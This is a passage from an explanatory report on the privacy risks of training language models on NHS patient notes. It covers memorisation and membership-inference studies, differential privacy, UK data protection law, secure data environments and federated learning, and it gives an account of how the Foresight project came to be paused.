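| What the questioner knows | Average AUC for six diagnoses | Gap between trained and untrained patients |
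|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, occupation and family details | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus the name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus the name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, clinician and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The facts in the last row would fit in an appointment letter. With them, the AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. About 96% of the outputs also contained at least one passage copied from the patient's own notes, and those outputs drew on nearly three notes on average. A relative who opened the letter could therefore, in principle, use the model to learn about visits the letter did not mention.

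These figures look more alarming than they would in ordinary use, for two reasons. First, the AUCs cover only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis, which for abortion and HIV was about a third of outputs on average across the tests. Second, about half the patients in each comparison had the diagnosis. When the model disclosed an abortion, it was right 98% of the time, but with the same error rates that would fall to about 80% in a group where 8% of patients had had an abortion, roughly the proportion in the training data.

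The amount of text a model copied from patient notes was a poor guide to harm. About 36% of the copied tokens were headings, standard negative findings or similar template text, and 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's records. But of the passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. Repeating text from note to note therefore probably makes models more likely to memorise sensitive details.

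The researchers tested the model straight after pretraining. Training it further as a chat assistant might suppress the copying or make it more willing to answer questions about patients. The researchers present the results as evidence that such leakage can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

### Tests of membership

The evidence on membership is weaker. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested Llemr, a model that answers questions about hospital records. Its training questions came from MIMIC-IV, a later release of the American collection. Each patient's history consisted mainly of structured events such as tests and prescriptions. The team compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the training data with 10,000 from outside it.

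The test's AUC was 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. When it wrongly flagged 1% of unseen pairs, it flagged only 1.5% of training pairs. Rewording the questions gave almost the same result, so the small signal did not depend on having the exact text.

A test may find little because the method used is weak. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) compared nine methods on other fine-tuned models. On a dataset called MedInstruct, the methods' detection rates for one model ranged from about 1% to 54%, at the same 1% false-alarm rate. Those figures can't be applied to hospital notes, but they are a good reason not to call a model safe after trying one method.

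### Models trained on coded data

Models can also retain information from coded data. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, studied EHRMamba2, a model trained on coded data from MIMIC-IV to predict a patient's later codes. Given only basic facts such as age, it never predicted a sensitive diagnosis in more than 30% of its simulated futures for any patient. Given the first 50 codes of the record, with any that pointed directly to the condition removed, it exceeded that 30% threshold for mental health conditions 202 times and was right in 72% of those cases.

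Many correct predictions are ones a useful model should make. In one record, a very low count of a type of immune cell led the model to predict HIV, as a doctor might. The model also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of simulated futures for a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than falls and a short emergency visit. The researchers flagged that case for further checks, such as changing the age to see whether the prediction depended on that patient.

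Researchers found no statistically significant sign that the model revealed whether a patient's records were in its training data. They flagged two rare diagnoses that led the model to predict sensitive conditions, although both diagnoses pointed to those conditions anyway. They also recommended separate checks for patients over 85, who made up about 5% of the data and are easier to identify. The model produced rare codes less often than they occurred in the data, so a model won't necessarily repeat a detail just because it is rare.

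The patient records in these experiments all came from the United States, where templates and billing rules shape what doctors write, so the share of copied template text may differ in NHS notes. Nothing in the results suggests that a model trained on NHS notes would reveal none of their contents, and a trust that trains one would need to test it on its own patients' records.

### Reducing the risk

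The simplest defence is to avoid training on notes when prompting works well enough, because prompting does not change the model's parameters. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on the Yale records raised the share of cases in which its first suggested diagnosis was correct from 48.6% to 54.8%. Current general models are much stronger than Llama 3, so a trust should check that training on its notes still brings enough benefit to justify the risk.

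If training is worthwhile, a trust can de-identify the notes first. This should weaken the link that Ronaghi and colleagues found between an appointment letter and a patient's history, because the model would not have learned the history alongside the patient's name and date of birth. They did not test this. Some names and indirect identifiers would remain, and the model would lose accuracy mainly because of text deleted by mistake.

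Li and colleagues checked 200 outputs, chosen because they resembled the original notes, for details that their identifier-detection tool had missed. They found 30 identifying details and 98 other items they considered sensitive. Many of these were not very serious, since 23 of the 30 were the patient's sex and many of the 98 were test results or statements that a relative had given the history. But 19 of the 98 concerned substance use or similar matters, which a tool that looks for names and dates would leave in.

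Software can remove duplicates by deleting paragraphs that staff copied forward and keeping the first version. This would only partly protect privacy, because most of the revealing passages in the American family practice test did not recur in the patient's notes. It could also remove clinically useful information, since a problem that appears in every letter may be one that persists. None of the clinical experiments measured how removing duplicates affects accuracy.

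A trade-off between accuracy and copying has been measured only for the number of passes through the training data. When Li and colleagues trained a medical version of Llama 3 on the Yale records, its diagnoses were most accurate after seven passes. By the tenth pass, accuracy had fallen and the share of outputs with copied text had risen from 7.5% to 11.6%. But copying had already increased substantially by the third or fourth pass, so stopping early enough to avoid this would have made the model less accurate.

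A trust can also limit who may query the model, record their queries and restrict the output, for example to a diagnosis code instead of free text. These controls need not make the model less accurate, but they prevent other hospitals from using it and outside researchers from checking it. They also do less to stop insiders, because hospital staff can see the appointment details that made Ronaghi and colleagues' model most revealing.

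### What differential privacy guarantees

Testing shows only what particular methods managed to extract. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on what any method could learn from a model about one patient's contribution to the training data. Developers usually achieve it by capping how much each record can change the model's parameters at each training step, then adding random noise.

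Suppose D and D′ are two sets of notes that are identical except that one includes Mrs Ellery's record and the other doesn't. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models:

> Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one patient's record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a result with a 1% probability without Mrs Ellery's record could have a probability of at most about 2.7% with it, because e is about 2.7.

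The next table shows the consequences for membership inference, again with δ = 0. The last column is for someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the patient's record was in the training data.

| ε | Most training patients a test could detect with 1% false alarms | Greatest certainty that a patient was included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 20% | 95% |
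| 8 | Almost all | 99.97% |

A supplier's claim that its model is "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of ε. When ε is 8, the formal guarantee is very weak, although the model may resist real tests better than the guarantee requires. The 1.5% detection rate for Llemr is within the limit for ε = 1, but that result came from particular tests on one model, whereas training with ε = 1 would impose the limit on every possible test.

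A trust also has to check whether the guarantee applies to each note or to each patient. If it protects each note separately at ε = 0.1, a patient with 40 notes may have protection only at ε = 4, which allows their notes to make a result about 55 times more likely. The trust should therefore ask for a guarantee for each patient. Even that would not fully protect a family whose details appear in several relatives' records. Differential privacy also does not prevent inferences from general medical knowledge, such as that a patient taking apixaban may have atrial fibrillation.

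The noise that differential privacy adds makes a model less accurate. The loss tends to be greatest for rare conditions, because the noise obscures patterns that appear in only a few patients' records. A larger training set reduces the loss. Nemecek and colleagues mention differential privacy only as a defence to develop, and none of the clinical experiments measured how much it would reduce accuracy. A trust considering it would therefore have to train the model with and without it and compare the results.

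### Is the model itself personal data?

A trained model is stored as numbers, called parameters, but the law covers information about an identifiable person in any form. If someone could obtain information about Mrs Ellery from the parameters by means reasonably likely to be used, the model would contain her personal data. Whoever held the model would need a lawful basis for keeping and using it.

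The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) accepts that trained models can reveal personal data they were trained on. Its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) rejects some developers' argument that their models do not store personal data. It says models may retain training data in a form that allows people to retrieve it, which matters particularly for models that anyone can download. The response gives no threshold for this risk and says more research is needed on when and how it arises.

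On 8 October 2026 the regulator, now called the Information Commission, published further expectations for developers of generative AI. In *Mind the gap* (2026), a comparison written for the privacy profession's trade body, Jameson finds that British and EU guidance broadly agree but differ on practical details, documentation and the treatment of special category data, which includes health information.

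The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) gives a more explicit test, though it does not bind British regulators or courts. Under this test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, and that queries could produce such data, whether or not the user intended it. Under the opinion, regulators should decide case by case, using the developer's evidence about the training data, the safeguards and the model's resistance to attacks.

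Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view in July 2024. According to the legal site LexBlog, it argued that large language models considered on their own are anonymous and do not involve processing personal data. That position is hard to maintain for the model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained, which reproduced patients' notes from facts that many relatives would know. The results for Llemr would help a developer argue that its model was anonymous, but would not be enough on their own, because the tests covered only membership.

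### If a patient asks for erasure

Suppose Mrs Ellery learns that a model was trained on her notes and asks for her data to be erased. If the model is anonymous, it contains nothing of hers to erase, although the training notes may still be personal data. Otherwise, her rights also apply to the model. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* states that organisations need a way to act on requests about both the training data and the model.

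A patient may have no right to have her data erased. The right does not apply where a controller needs the data for a task in the public interest, so a trust relying on public task as its lawful basis can often refuse. Research has a separate exemption if erasure would seriously impair the work. A company relying on legitimate interests is in a weaker position because, if the patient objects, it has to show compelling grounds that override her interests. The ICO also expects it to consider each request individually.

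The company might propose a filter that blocks any output containing her name. The ICO warns that this may not be sufficient, because a filter doesn't remove the data from the model. Mondaq's *Get ready to address data subject rights requests affecting your AI systems* advises that an organisation may have to retrain the model. "Machine unlearning", which aims to remove one record's influence without full retraining, might eventually be cheaper. However, most responses to the ICO's 2024 consultation that discussed it described it as theoretical.

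The company may also reply that it can't tell whether any of the model's contents relate to her. Under Article 11 of the UK GDPR, it would have to show that this is so and let her supply more information. She might then have to give the company her name, date of birth and details of her hospital visits so that it could look for traces of her notes.

The EDPB's opinion also deals with models whose developers used personal data unlawfully. If the model still contains those data, another organisation should check appropriately how the developer obtained them before deploying it. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect its later use. A British trust buying a model trained on another hospital's notes does not have to follow the opinion, but it would be sensible to ask the supplier for evidence of how the notes were obtained and whether the model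 is anonymous.

Erasure is much easier if the developer has kept a record of whose notes went into each version of the model. The developer can then leave Mrs Ellery's notes out when it trains the next version. Without that record, it may not know which versions her request affects. It also can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

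## Where are models trained, and what may leave?

British teams usually train models on patient notes using either a hospital's own computers or a secure data environment (SDE), a computer system in which approved users analyse data that stay inside it. Researchers can normally take tables and charts out of an SDE once staff have checked them. A trained model is much harder to check, and it may retain some of the notes.

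### The Five Safes

Hospitals and national bodies traditionally sent researchers a copy of the data. Once a copy leaves, the sender can't see who opens it or where it goes next, as the UK Biobank files on GitHub showed. The UK Health Data Research Alliance's *TRE Green Paper* proposed that researchers instead analyse the data where it is held. "TRE" stands for trusted research environment, another name for an SDE. A government-commissioned review by Ben Goldacre, an Oxford researcher, recommended the same change for England in 2022.

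Most British environments follow the Five Safes, a framework that the Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. It asks five questions:

- Safe people: has the researcher had training and agreed to the rules?
- Safe projects: is the use lawful, ethical and of benefit to the public?
- Safe settings: does the computer system prevent people from copying the data?
- Safe data: has someone removed as much identifying detail as the project allows?
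- Safe outputs: could anything the researcher takes away identify a patient?

A strong safeguard can make up for a weak one. For patient notes, the weak one is usually de-identification, because software misses some names and leaves most indirect identifiers in place. The other four safeguards therefore matter more for notes than for coded data.

### From login to export request

In the cardiology project described earlier, a university team wants to fine-tune a model on 30,000 clinic letters. Suppose the trust has removed identifiers from the letters and put them in an SDE. Details vary between environments, but the data scientist would typically work as follows.

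Before she gets an account, she takes a course on confidentiality, and her university signs an agreement with penalties for misuse. She logs in from her laptop with a password and a second check, such as a code on her phone. The laptop then shows a desktop that runs on the environment's servers. She can read the letters there but can't download them, paste text into her own files or open a website. She could still photograph the screen, so the environment also relies on her training, the agreement and a log of her activity.

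Her project folder contains only the letters that the approvals cover. NHS England's *NHS Research Secure Data Environment Network and NHS DigiTrials* lists Python, R and SQL among the standard programming tools the environments supply. She also needs a language model to fine-tune, so she asks staff to import one whose parameters anyone can download. They scan the files for malicious code before importing them. She trains the model on most of the letters and tests it on the rest. She now has the fine-tuned model and a table of its error rates.

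To take the table out, she submits an export request that explains what the file contains and how she produced it. Staff from outside the project check the file and either release it or ask for changes. Beeley's *Trusted Research Environments* quotes the Goldacre review, which calls this step "a final manual check". She can submit the model the same way, but the staff can't read it as they would a table.

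### Which arrangements hold notes?

A trust's own CogStack store usually gives developers the fullest text. The store at King's College Hospital, for example, holds the original documents, and staff can train models on them without sending them elsewhere. But few hospitals can do this. *Understanding Views Around the Creation of a Consented, Donated Databank* (Fitzpatrick, 2023) reports that UK research on clinical text takes place mostly in large trusts with university links and their own language-processing experts.

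The South London and Maudsley trust has run Clinical Record Interactive Search (CRIS) since about 2008. CRIS gives approved researchers a searchable, de-identified copy of the trust's mental health records, including notes and letters. Its software takes the names and addresses in the fixed fields of a patient's record, including those of listed relatives, and masks them wherever they appear in the text. A nickname, a misspelling or a neighbour's name can remain, because it isn't in those fields. Mental health notes also describe families, jobs and crises at length, so they contain many details that could indirectly identify a patient.

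The trust manages this with other safeguards. Researchers work inside its network, and the committee led by people who use the trust's services considers every proposal. Patients can also ask the trust to leave their records out of CRIS. This local opt-out is useful because the national one does not normally apply to data that a hospital treats as anonymous.

London's secure data environment (SDE) is a network of systems. According to an overview from the SDE, CogStack processes free text from GP records inside the London Data Service, which links GP and hospital data. The hospitals' own records stay in their systems, and the analysis runs at each hospital, an approach called federation.

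Notes are less common elsewhere in England. The national environment run by NHS England holds coded data, while the regional ones concentrate on material such as scans and genetic data. Writing as programme director of the Kent, Medway and Sussex environment, Dampney said in *Unlocking health and care data for research and innovation* that access to de-identified clinical notes could be "transformative", but that the network had yet to achieve it. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which stopped collecting free text in 2013, now offers pseudonymised GP data in its own environment, according to Understanding Patient Data's *Secure Data Environment Survey* (2024).

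Scotland has gone further with text. Fitzpatrick describes an arrangement in which Dundee's Health Informatics Centre, the Edinburgh-based service DataLoch and Scotland's national research data service work with language researchers at the University of Edinburgh and supply data through secure environments. SATRE's *Health Informatics Centre Trusted Research Environment (HIC-TRE), University of Dundee* is the Dundee centre's published assessment of its own environment against a common specification. It is weaker evidence than an independent audit, but it shows how the centre answered each requirement. In Wales, the SAIL Databank receives only the medical terms that NHS software extracts from letters.

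| Arrangement | What researchers can use |
|---|---|
| A trust's CogStack store | Original notes, usually identifiable |
| CRIS, South London and Maudsley | De-identified notes and coded data |
| London environment | Linked coded data, processed text from GP records, and hospital records through federation |
| Scottish safe havens | Coded data, and de-identified notes for some projects |
| SAIL Databank, Wales | Coded data, including terms extracted from letters |
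| NHS England's national environment | Coded data only |
| Clinical Practice Research Datalink | Coded GP data |

A team that wants to fine-tune a model on whole hospital letters in England will therefore usually have to work with the trust that wrote them.

### Why a model is harder to check than a table

Suppose the data scientist's table shows how many patients stopped taking apixaban at four clinics: 34, 3, 58 and 41, for a total of 136. The checker would flag the 3, because a nurse who recognises two of those patients might work out who the third is. Many environments hide any count below a fixed number, such as five or ten. The checker would also have to hide a second count or the total, since anyone could otherwise subtract the three visible counts from 136 to recover the 3. These rules are well established, and a trained person can apply them in minutes.

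No similar rule works for a language model. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a file of about 16 gigabytes. No single parameter corresponds to a patient, and whatever the model retained about Mrs Ellery's fall could be spread across millions of parameters. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) points out that a checker who sees nothing revealing in a model has no reason to conclude that it is safe. The study also found that research environments generally lacked mature ways to check models and relied on manual methods that were probably inadequate.

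Some simpler models are easier to inspect. A decision tree sorts patients into groups using a series of criteria, such as whether they are over 75. If one group contains a single patient, the tree reveals that patient's result, just as a count of one would. Checkers can set a minimum group size for decision trees, but they have to run and test a language model to find out what it retains.

### GRAIMATTER and SACRO-ML

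In September 2022, GRAIMATTER, a project led from the University of Dundee, published recommendations on releasing models. It recommended that researchers say, when they apply, whether they hope to take a model out, so that the environment can plan and charge for the checks. Staff should run simulated attacks on the model before releasing it, and contracts should limit what recipients may do with it. If the risk is too high, the environment can keep the model and let others send it queries. The project also recommended training for researchers and for the staff who check outputs.

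SACRO-ML is a set of free software tools built with funding from GRAIMATTER and a related project. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes its two parts. One part works while the researcher builds the model, warning of settings that are likely to make the model memorise records and using differentially private training where that is available. The environment's staff record their limits in a file that researchers can't edit. One limit is the smallest group allowed in a decision tree, for which the usual default is a single record.

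The other part consists of attacks on the finished model. One membership test compares the model's output for a record with the outputs of similar models trained with and without that record. A harsher version also gives the attacker the model's outputs for known training and test records, which a real attacker would not have. This version is meant to estimate the worst case, since somebody may invent a better attack after the model's release.

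A further test removes one value from a record and checks whether the model helps to restore it. If the test restored the value for 12% of training records and 8% of other records, the ratio of these rates would be 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model reveals information about the patients in its training data beyond what anyone could infer from general medical patterns.

Smith and colleagues object to judging models by average scores, because an average can hide a few badly exposed patients. Suppose an attack identified 10 of 10,000 training patients with certainty and could only guess about the rest. Its AUC would be 0.5005, when guessing alone would give 0.5. A checker who looked only at the average would approve the model, but would reject a table that exposed ten patients.

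SACRO-ML was built for models other than language models, which is its main limitation for clinical text. The version the paper describes works mainly with models built in scikit-learn and Keras, two common programming libraries, and its attacks use predictions such as the probability of a diagnosis. It has no test for whether a language model will write out part of a patient's letter. Staff deciding whether a fine-tuned language model may leave their environment would need to add such tests, for example by prompting the model with the details in an appointment letter.

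There is also little evidence of routine use. The paper doesn't name any environment that has adopted the tools, although two of its authors worked for NHS National Services Scotland. HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, shows its support for the work by listing SACRO-ML and GRAIMATTER among the foundations for its AI strategy, but this doesn't show that environments are using the tools.

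### Should a model ever leave?

The argument for never exporting a model is simplest when the model generates text. NHS England tells the public that researchers use SDEs "without the data ever leaving the environment". Exporting a model that can reproduce notes would break that promise. Even if a model passes today's tests, a future attack may extract more from it.

The case against a ban is partly scientific. Smith and colleagues note that other researchers cannot reproduce a result if the model has to stay where its developers trained it. A hospital also needs to know whether a model works on its own notes. The AnonCAT model trained at King's, for example, needed tuning at Guy's and St Thomas', which nobody would have discovered if it had stayed at King's. A ban would also keep a useful model from patients elsewhere, which weakens the public-benefit argument for training it on patient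 notes.

A ban on exporting any model would be too broad, because the risk depends on what the model produces and where it goes. A model that only outputs drug codes can reveal less than one that writes letters, and a second hospital's secure system is safer than a public website. A sensible compromise for the cardiology model would be to send it to another hospital's secure environment, test it on that hospital's letters and release only the scores. This would show whether the model works elsewhere without making it public. A company that wanted to sell the model widely would need more than this, so it would have a good reason to develop its product without training on patients' notes.

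### Too little computing power

Even with approval, a team may not be able to train its model inside an SDE. Teams train language models on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Adjusting every parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model commonly takes about 128 gigabytes of memory (16 bytes per parameter), plus the memory needed to process the text. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need much less memory, but still need a GPU.

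In *NHS Secure Data Environments, University Compute Infrastructure, and the UK's International Competitiveness*, Hetherington and Abubakar (2026) report that most regional environments lack the GPUs and other computing power that modern AI research requires. Where it is available, this computing power usually comes bundled with commercial cloud services at four to ten times the price of equivalent university capacity. University College London, which published the report, runs its own computing facilities, so it has an interest in the comparison. University prices may also leave out some costs that a cloud company has to recover.

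The shortage encourages teams to use smaller models, which may retain less text but are usually less accurate. It also encourages them to move notes to more powerful machines, which then need the same protections as the original environment. *FRIDGE* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes a project at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, that extends an existing environment's rules to part of a supercomputer.

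South West SDE's *Funding awarded for three national health data transformation projects* (2026) announces a project in which the public and experts will help develop the governance a regional environment would need to apply for national AI computing. HTN's *Supercomputer in Cambridge launches to support health data studies and AI development* reports that the new Zenith machine will support health research and the development of NHS AI tools. Until environments have approved links to such machines, national investment in supercomputers will do little to help teams working on patient notes.

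### Training at each hospital

In federated learning, the training moves between hospitals and the notes stay where they are. Suppose one hospital has 30,000 cardiology letters and another has 10,000. A coordinator sends both the same model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own letters and returns the changed parameters, A from the larger hospital and B from the smaller. The coordinator combines them in proportion to the number of letters:

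> New parameters = (30,000 × A + 10,000 × B) ÷ 40,000

The coordinator sends the combined model back, and the process repeats until the model stops improving.

The hospitals therefore release parameters and letter counts but no letters. Some risk remains because the parameters depend on the notes. In experiments, researchers have reconstructed training text from participants' updates, most easily when an update came from only a few records. Cryptographic methods can let the coordinator see only the combined result. But the finished model can still contain memorised notes, and every participating hospital receives a copy, so it needs the same export checks as a model trained in one place.

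Federated learning also requires GPUs and compatible software at every hospital, along with someone to check the incoming code. A model trained this way at two hospitals may still fail at a third that formats its notes differently. The main advantage of federated learning is that it avoids building one large collection of notes, where a single breach could expose every patient.

In a simpler form of federation, researchers run ordinary analyses where the data is held. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on GP records, runs researchers' programs on coded data and releases only checked results. The South West SDE is assessing what it would take to adopt OpenSAFELY's tools. Adopting them could make research on coded data safer, but would not provide a way to train a language model on letters.

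### Synthetic notes

Synthetic notes are invented documents that resemble real ones. A developer can write them from templates or public medical knowledge, in which case no patient information leaves the hospital. But a model trained on real notes may copy passages from them into the synthetic notes it generates, so the hospital has to check these much as it would check de-identified notes.

Realistic synthetic notes are most useful for preparation. The cardiology team could use them to write and debug its code outside the SDE, then run the finished code on real letters inside. Synthetic notes are less suitable for judging accuracy because they may omit the odd abbreviations and half-finished sentences that cause errors, and rare cases are the hardest to imitate without copying somebody's record. The tagger that Hellemans and colleagues trained only on synthetic notes gave mixed results on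 real ones, so a developer should still test a model on real notes before a hospital relies on it.

### Notes that patients donate

A donated collection would contain real notes from patients who had explicitly agreed to this use. In the approach Fitzpatrick describes, researchers would develop their tools on a sample of donated notes outside the NHS and then run them on other patients' notes inside it. Patients, clinicians, data governance staff and researchers in that study's focus groups supported the idea.

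Here the notes themselves would leave the hospital, perhaps with identifiers removed. Consent would settle confidentiality for the patient who gave it but would not cover relatives such as Mrs Ellery's son Daniel. Somebody might also recognise a donor, and a model trained on the collection could memorise its contents. The collection would need its own secure environment unless donors had knowingly accepted wider release.

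Donors may also differ from other patients. Focus group participants expected more donations from white, middle-class people and fewer from people with rare diseases or sensitive histories. A tool developed on such a collection might work worst on the notes of the people least willing to donate. The collection would still help British researchers, who often develop their tools on the American MIMIC notes because they lack local ones.

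### The ICO's 2026 draft guidance

The ICO has proposed guidance covering research, archiving and statistics that is directly relevant to these arrangements. Its *Consultation on draft guidance about anonymisation, pseudonymisation and research* (2026) opened on 24 August and closed in October.

*ICO consults on draft guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation for research* (Leiu, 2026) reports that the draft treats secure environments and federated access as ways to reduce risk, but that neither automatically makes data anonymous. The same applies to synthetic data generated from personal data. Organisations still have to assess whether anyone can identify a patient in the circumstances. For example, a trust could not declare its letters anonymous just because researchers read them in a secure data environment.

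Under the draft, free text also needs particular care. A&O Shearman's *ICO launches consultation on draft guidance regarding anonymisation and pseudonymisation for research* (2026) reports that the draft warns against relying only on machine-learning tools to remove identifiers and suggests the Five Safes as a possible framework. These points fit the evidence on de-identification well. The final version may differ. A separate ICO guide to the research rules, updated on 18 November 2026, already reflects the 2025 Act.

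### What the Health Data Research Service will do

The government set up the Health Data Research Service (HDRS) to make NHS data easier for approved researchers to use. The Prime Minister announced it in April 2025, and NHS England's *Health Data Research Service* describes it as a single secure gateway to health and care data. HDRS is a government company, chaired by Baroness Blackwood, and is separate from HDR UK. The ABPI, the drug industry's trade body, puts the government's commitment at £500 million in *Pharmaceutical industry priorities for the Health Data Research Service* (2026). The funding lasts only five years, according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026).

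The service is paying for 43 projects to improve research infrastructure across the UK, including the South West's work on AI computing. HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) announced another eleven projects, worth £7.2 million, on 6 December. They include linking 750,000 heart scans to patients' records, combining tissue from 1,500 bowel cancer cases with clinical and genetic data, and comparing children's care across 14 hospitals. Researchers will analyse the data in secure environments.

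This purpose does not exclude clinical text, but text has not been a priority so far. NHS England's *SDE operational readiness report, Q4 2025/26* reviewed England's 12 environments before HDRS began work. Its plans for full coverage name imaging, pathology, genomics and structured data. In a 2026 review for the research funder Wellcome, the innovation charity Nesta suggested that HDRS invest in clinical information "locked in unstructured text", and that accreditation standards for secure environments require enough computing power alongside the data.

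If HDRS does add notes, it will have to decide how to treat patients who have opted out. medConfidential's *HDRS could be good* (2026) argues that the service should not process data about anyone who has opted out of research. That would go further than the national opt-out does now, and the service would lose some data.

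## Why was the Foresight project paused?

NHS England paused Foresight in 2025 after GPs' leaders objected that researchers were training it on GP data meant only for Covid-19 research. Foresight is a model that predicts what may happen next to a patient, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a hospital admission. The paused version was a national model trained on coded data, with no clinical text, but it grew out of a model built from hospital notes. The dispute was largely about who may approve a new use of records the NHS already holds, so it could also arise over notes.

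### The hospital version

*Foresight* (2022), a preprint by researchers in London, describes a model built from the notes of two NHS trusts, King's College Hospital and South London and Maudsley, and from the American MIMIC-III collection. Software replaced each document with the clinical concepts it mentioned and arranged them by date. Mrs Ellery's timeline might include a fall, then atrial fibrillation, then apixaban. The model, which had the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, learned to predict the next concept in a timeline, much as GPT-2 predicts the next word in a text.

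The model was therefore trained on concepts rather than sentences, so it could not have reproduced one of Mrs Ellery's letters, although it might have retained an unusual sequence of events from her record.

*Zero-shot Medical Event Prediction Using a Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2025), by another team, lists the three datasets as covering 1.5 million, 27,929 and 46,520 people. The final Foresight paper, published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2024, gives a lower total of 811,336, presumably because many of the King's patients had too few recorded concepts to make a useful timeline. The South London and Maudsley notes came from the trust's CRIS database, under its ethics approval and usual safeguards.

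In the researchers' tests, at least one of the model's ten most likely predictions for a patient's next new disorder was right 68% of the time at King's, 76% at South London and Maudsley and 88% in the American data. Five clinicians also reviewed 34 invented patient histories and judged the model's top prediction relevant in 33. These are good results for a research model, but allowing ten guesses makes the test easier, and a relevant prediction may still be wrong. The study did not test whether the predictions would improve patients' care.

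### The national version

Researchers at King's College London and University College London began the national version of Foresight in December 2023. Working inside NHS England's secure data environment, they set up its first cluster of several graphics processors with support from Amazon Web Services and Databricks. Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the project used Meta's Llama 2 model.

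The national model treats each coded event in a patient's history like a word in a sentence. To estimate a risk, it generates many possible futures for the same patient. If 12 of 100 simulated futures included a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk would be 12%. According to *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of slides by the researchers, the model can forecast any outcome in its vocabulary at any point in time. Most models built during the pandemic predicted a single outcome, such as death among patients admitted with Covid-19.

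Published figures for the project's size differ. The slides give eight datasets, 57 million people and about 8 billion events. Becaris Publishing gives more than 10 billion events, recorded between November 2018 and December 2023. The project's public register entry, HDR UK's *CCU078*, lists 29 datasets. The team probably had permission to open all 29 and used eight for training. *The Adolescent Health Study*, a medConfidential post discussing the preprint the researchers released in August 2026, refers to 55 million patients. This figure may be lower because it leaves out people whose records the team excluded or kept for testing. Either way, the data covered nearly everyone in England.

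The researchers wanted national coverage so that the data would include people whom research often leaves out. Chris Tomlinson, who led the work at University College London, argued that national data represent minority groups and people with rare diseases. A model trained on one London hospital's patients may predict poorly for people who differ from them.

### From a pandemic dataset to a pause

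The disputed records came from GPs. In 2020 the NHS began collecting coded data from practices across England under the COVID-19 Public Health Directions 2020, formal instructions from the government. The dataset, GPES Data for Pandemic Planning and Research, leaves out patients who have registered a separate opt-out with their GP, according to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint about Foresight by the campaign group medConfidential.

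A consortium of universities got access to the dataset for research on Covid-19 and other health conditions. HDR UK applied on the consortium's behalf through its British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre. NHS England's agreement covered the whole programme, and the centre's own board approved individual projects within it, including Foresight on 22 December 2023.

The researchers announced the project on 7 May 2025. NIHR UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* promoted it as a world first that could transform patient care. On 15 May, NHS England discussed Foresight with its Advisory Group for Data, which advises on uses of national data. According to medConfidential, the minutes confirm that the project was "novel".

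A joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) then wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data as a precaution and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). NHS England told Pulse that it had agreed to a pause while its data protection officer carried out a review. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reported the pause on 4 June.

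According to medConfidential, the advisory group's minutes of 5 June record that NHS England suspended Foresight pending an investigation and stopped letting the consortium approve its own projects. New projects would go to the advisory group first. The change to approvals probably matters more in the long run than the suspension, because more than 100 other projects had not gone through the group, by medConfidential's count.

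A week later the group considered eight projects that were waiting to start under the same agreement. Foresight was not among them. The minutes, NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), show that members supported four and did not support the other four. medConfidential's complaint, dated 6 July, slightly overstates this by saying that the group failed to support a majority.

On 7 August the group received a spoken update on Foresight in a confidential session, according to NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2025).

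### What the Information Commissioner found

The ICO investigated after the BMA complained, and medConfidential also complained. Very little of the investigation is public, and the report does not seem to be, according to medConfidential. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) is a log entry dated 26 September 2025 about a request for the regulator's correspondence with NHS England on Foresight, part of which the ICO withheld. It gives no findings from the investigation.

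The fullest account of the outcome therefore comes from medConfidential, a complainant. According to medConfidential, the ICO found that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not. The ICO also found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules, but accepted NHS England's view that it was Covid-19 research. medConfidential mentions no fine. It disputes the findings about who the data controller was and whether this was Covid-19 research, so it had no obvious reason to invent them, but readers can't tell from its summary how the ICO reasoned or what evidence it saw.

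### Was it Covid-19 research?

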